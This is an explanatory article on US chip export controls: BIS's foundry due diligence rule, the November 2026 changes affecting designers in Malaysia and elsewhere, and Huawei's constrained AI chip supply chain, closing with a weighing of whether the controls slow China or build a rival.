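Authorised status is a temporary alternative for designers from Taiwan and most US allies. They have to give their foundry information about themselves, and the foundry reports the product names and quantities to BIS every quarter. The foundry also fills in a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether anyone in the deal seems to be paying too much or whether the final destination is a freight company. If the answer to such a question is yes, the foundry has to investigate before it goes ahead.

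Authorised chip designers can keep that status until the end of 2026 without applying for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the cut-off from 13 April to 31 December in its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). After that, a designer remains authorised for only 180 days from the date it applied. A designer that applies on 31 December would be covered until 29 June 2027, but the 180 days for one that applied on 1 June 2026 would have run out by then, so companies seem to benefit from waiting until the last moment. BIS expected the extension to lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. If most of the requests arrive in December, the agency may struggle to decide them within six months.

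CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. They were also legally linked, because a chip that the foundry rule presumed to be an AI chip would have needed a licence for export almost anywhere under the Diffusion Rule. Once BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, the presumption lost most of its effect outside the countries where exports already required licences.

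### What changed in November 2026?

The remote access rule of November 2026 also revised the foundry rule. According to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean trade press, some designers can no longer rely on a transistor count from the foundry or packaging firm and must now be approved or authorised themselves. This applies to any designer located in, or with its ultimate parent in, country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or one of the five countries, such as Malaysia, that newly need a licence for AI chips.

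The change is aimed at Chinese companies that set up a subsidiary in South-East Asia, keep each chip below the transistor limit and order from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese technology companies that register in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. They may want to look less Chinese for ordinary commercial reasons, such as avoiding tariffs. A foundry has to find out which of these companies have a Chinese parent, and the Bureau of Industry and Security now expects it to check for indirect ownership and control as well.

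Small designers that have nothing to do with AI probably have the most to lose. 이 reports that they were the main users of the transistor count because they lacked approved status. A maker of camera chips could easily show that its product had too few transistors to be a large accelerator, but that evidence no longer helps if the company is in one of the affected countries. Korean firms could lose business too, as six of the 24 approved packaging firms, including Samsung, are Korean.

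The consequences for a company that wants its own AI chip depend on where it is based:

- **A start-up in Britain or France** can be an authorised designer for now and should apply for approval before the end of the year. If BIS refuses, it can still use the transistor count for small chips. Even a large accelerator can normally go to either country without a licence.
- **A company in the UAE** is in a better position than its neighbours, because the country joined group A:5 in July. It can qualify as an authorised designer if it has no Chinese parent. But unless it is one of the exempt buyers, such as G42, it still needs a licence to bring a real accelerator home.
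- **A Saudi company such as Humain** can't be authorised and can't use the transistor count. It needs approval even to have an ordinary advanced chip treated as ordinary.
- **A Chinese AI developer** can't be approved or authorised, wherever it registers a subsidiary. It needs a licence for any chip covered by the presumption.

Approval lets a designer state its own chip's performance and have the foundry accept the figure, but a powerful chip needs the same licence either way. The November change therefore matters little for an honest company with a large accelerator.

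Under the new restriction, a designer in a country outside the listed groups, such as the Philippines, can apparently still rely on a transistor count. A Chinese company could therefore try to avoid the restriction by setting up a subsidiary there, and the foundry would have to discover the Chinese parent through its ownership checks.

### A designer in Malaysia

Suppose a company in Penang has designed a simple 28nm power controller, a 12nm camera processor with 4 billion transistors, and a 5nm AI accelerator. It wants TSMC to make the chips and a firm in Taiwan to package them. The accelerator does 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of 16,000.

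TSMC would need to ask who designed each chip, where the designer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls part of the designer. It would also need to ask whether BIS has approved the designer, who will package the chips, and who will receive and use them. The packaging firm needs most of the same answers, because the presumption applies to it separately when it ships the finished product. If the accelerators are going to a data centre, both firms should ask whether it will rent computing power to Chinese companies.

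| Chip | Does the presumption apply? | Licence to ship it to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| 28nm power controller | No | Not under these rules |
| 12nm camera processor | Yes | Yes, unless BIS approves the designer |
| 5nm AI accelerator | Yes | Yes, even if BIS approves the designer |
| Any of the 12nm or 5nm chips, if the designer has a Chinese parent | Yes, and BIS can't approve the designer | Yes, and BIS would normally refuse an AI chip |

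Before November, the packaging firm could have counted the camera processor's transistors and shipped it. Now either the designer has to apply for approval or someone has to apply for a licence, even though the processor's 4 billion transistors are less than a seventh of the old limit. The foundry may be able to ship the finished chips straight to a customer in Germany without a licence, but the designer would still want samples in Penang for testing.

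The designer should get the licence for the accelerator before tape-out, since it could otherwise spend $40 million on masks for a chip it can't bring home. Even after a shipment is licensed, a data centre that rents more than 750 of these accelerators to Chinese companies passes the limit of 12 million and needs another licence.

The Malaysian government has been trying to move from assembling chips to owning designs. In October it presented six locally designed chips with combined potential sales of about $73.5 million (Hsiao, 2026, *Malaysia unveils six locally designed chips*). The economy minister said the companies still had to win customers and pass industry tests. The new rule will not apply to any of these chips made with older processes. A designer that needs a newer process now has to persuade BIS as well as its first customers, and a large customer may prefer a supplier in Taiwan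 without this problem.

### China's own supply chain

Huawei designs China's best-known AI accelerators, and SMIC makes most of the processors for them. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes with older equipment. Each extra pass takes time and increases the chance of a defect. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40% of Huawei's newest AI processors worked, twice the share a year earlier, and that the company was aiming for 60%.

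Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend processors in 2026, enough for about 800,000 of its two-processor 910C accelerators. These would do as much arithmetic as 640,000 H100s, or about 4% of the world's current annual supply of AI chips, which is about 20 gigawatts, equivalent to roughly 17 million H100s. Other Chinese companies design accelerators, but they compete with Huawei for much of the same factory capacity.

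High-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei's output of AI accelerators more than processor wafers do. Making 800,000 of its 910C accelerators a year takes 1.6 million working processors and 6.4 million stacks of memory. If a wafer holds 80 processors and 40% of them work, the processors need 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month, which is a fifth of the capacity of one typical phase of an advanced fab. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 accelerators. Huawei can also use Samsung memory it stockpiled before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, but only until that runs out.

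Huawei responded by designing its own memory for the Ascend 950, which it introduced in 2026. By the company's own figures, the accelerator does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. It would take five of them to match one GB300. Huawei makes up for the weaker chips by linking thousands of them together, which uses more electricity and network equipment. China has plenty of power, so the extra electricity use is less of a disadvantage there than in the United States.

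Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that it had only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Epoch AI attributed the gap to Huawei's low chip production and the poorer energy efficiency of its best chips.

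The chips are nevertheless good enough to run models for real customers. In December 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* reported that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published its software for running models on the chips, which should save other Chinese developers some of the work of leaving Nvidia. Training is harder. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical problems. Serving users on the Ascend 950 doesn't show that Huawei has solved those training problems.

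The Chinese government supports every stage of this supply chain. Its three national chip funds, set up in 2014, 2019 and 2024, raised a total of about 687 billion yuan ($95 billion). That equals only about a year and a half of TSMC's current capital spending, but local governments and state banks have added much more. The money hasn't always been well spent, and in 2022 the authorities investigated several of the first fund's managers for corruption.

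China also guarantees some demand for domestic chips and equipment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips, and in December that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers. These rules bring orders to Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, whose products factories might otherwise avoid. Beijing has also strengthened legal protection for chip designers. AsiaOne's *China steps up protection for chip designs in revised regulations* (2026) reported that, from 15 October, courts could award punitive damages for serious copying of chip layouts. This is a minor help compared with the shortage of memory and lithography machines.

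### Do the controls hold China back or build a rival?

Supporters of the controls can point to Huawei's small output. With its engineers and money, Huawei would surely order millions of accelerators from TSMC if it could. The Sophgo affair is good evidence for this, because Huawei apparently went to great trouble to get TSMC's processors even though SMIC was already making similar ones.

Critics reply that the controls gave Huawei the customers it lacked. Chinese internet companies used to buy Nvidia's chips and had little reason to put up with an unfamiliar accelerator and unreliable software. Once they couldn't count on Nvidia, they had to help Huawei fix its products. Chipmakers learn by producing, so each order that moves from Nvidia to Huawei improves the next generation of Chinese chips. In the critics' view, the controls have delayed China by a few years but created a competitor Washington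 can no longer influence.

The export controls affect Huawei in different ways, though they are often treated as one policy. Banning sales of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while barring TSMC from making Huawei's chips, or SMIC from buying EUV machines, limits how many chips Huawei can supply. If Washington wanted only to weaken Huawei, it would let Nvidia sell China plenty of chips and keep the restrictions on manufacturing. But those Nvidia chips would help Chinese AI developers, which the controls are mainly meant to slow down. The decision to consider H200 sales in 2026 moved policy somewhat towards allowing Nvidia to sell more chips to China.

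China wanted its own chip industry before these controls existed, and set up its first national chip fund in 2014, six years before Huawei lost access to TSMC. When the United States became more willing to allow Nvidia chip sales to China in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the chips. Lifting the controls would therefore not end China's push for self-reliance, although private companies would probably take part less eagerly.

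The evidence so far favours the view that controls are limiting China's computing power. Global production of AI computing power is more than tripling each year, so Huawei has to more than triple its output every year to keep its 4% share. If its output grew fivefold each year while the world's tripled, its share would reach about 19% after three years, but that would require far more memory than CXMT can make now. The critics' argument is about a later period, when China may have its own EUV machines, so nothing that happens in 2026 can refute it.

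Several figures would help to settle the question over the next few years:

| Figure | Suggests the controls are holding China back | Suggests they are building a rival |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of new AI computing power worldwide | Stays near 4% or falls | Rises for several years |
| High-bandwidth memory made in China | Too little for Huawei's planned output | Enough for all the processors SMIC can make |
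| Working processors per wafer at SMIC | Improves slowly once TSMC's processors run out | Approaches TSMC's results |
| Chinese machines in new advanced fabs | Common except in lithography | Common in lithography too |
| Leading Chinese models trained on Chinese chips | Few | Most |
| Huawei's sales where customers can also buy Nvidia | Very small or heavily subsidised | Growing without subsidies |

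Orders from Malaysia or the Gulf would be good evidence that Huawei can compete, provided the buyers could have bought Nvidia's chips instead. As long as BIS makes those buyers wait for licences, some may turn to Huawei simply because it can deliver first. The total number of chips Huawei sells would be a poorer guide, because it could double while China's share of computing power fell. Sales inside China are also hard to interpret when the government tells buyers what to choose.
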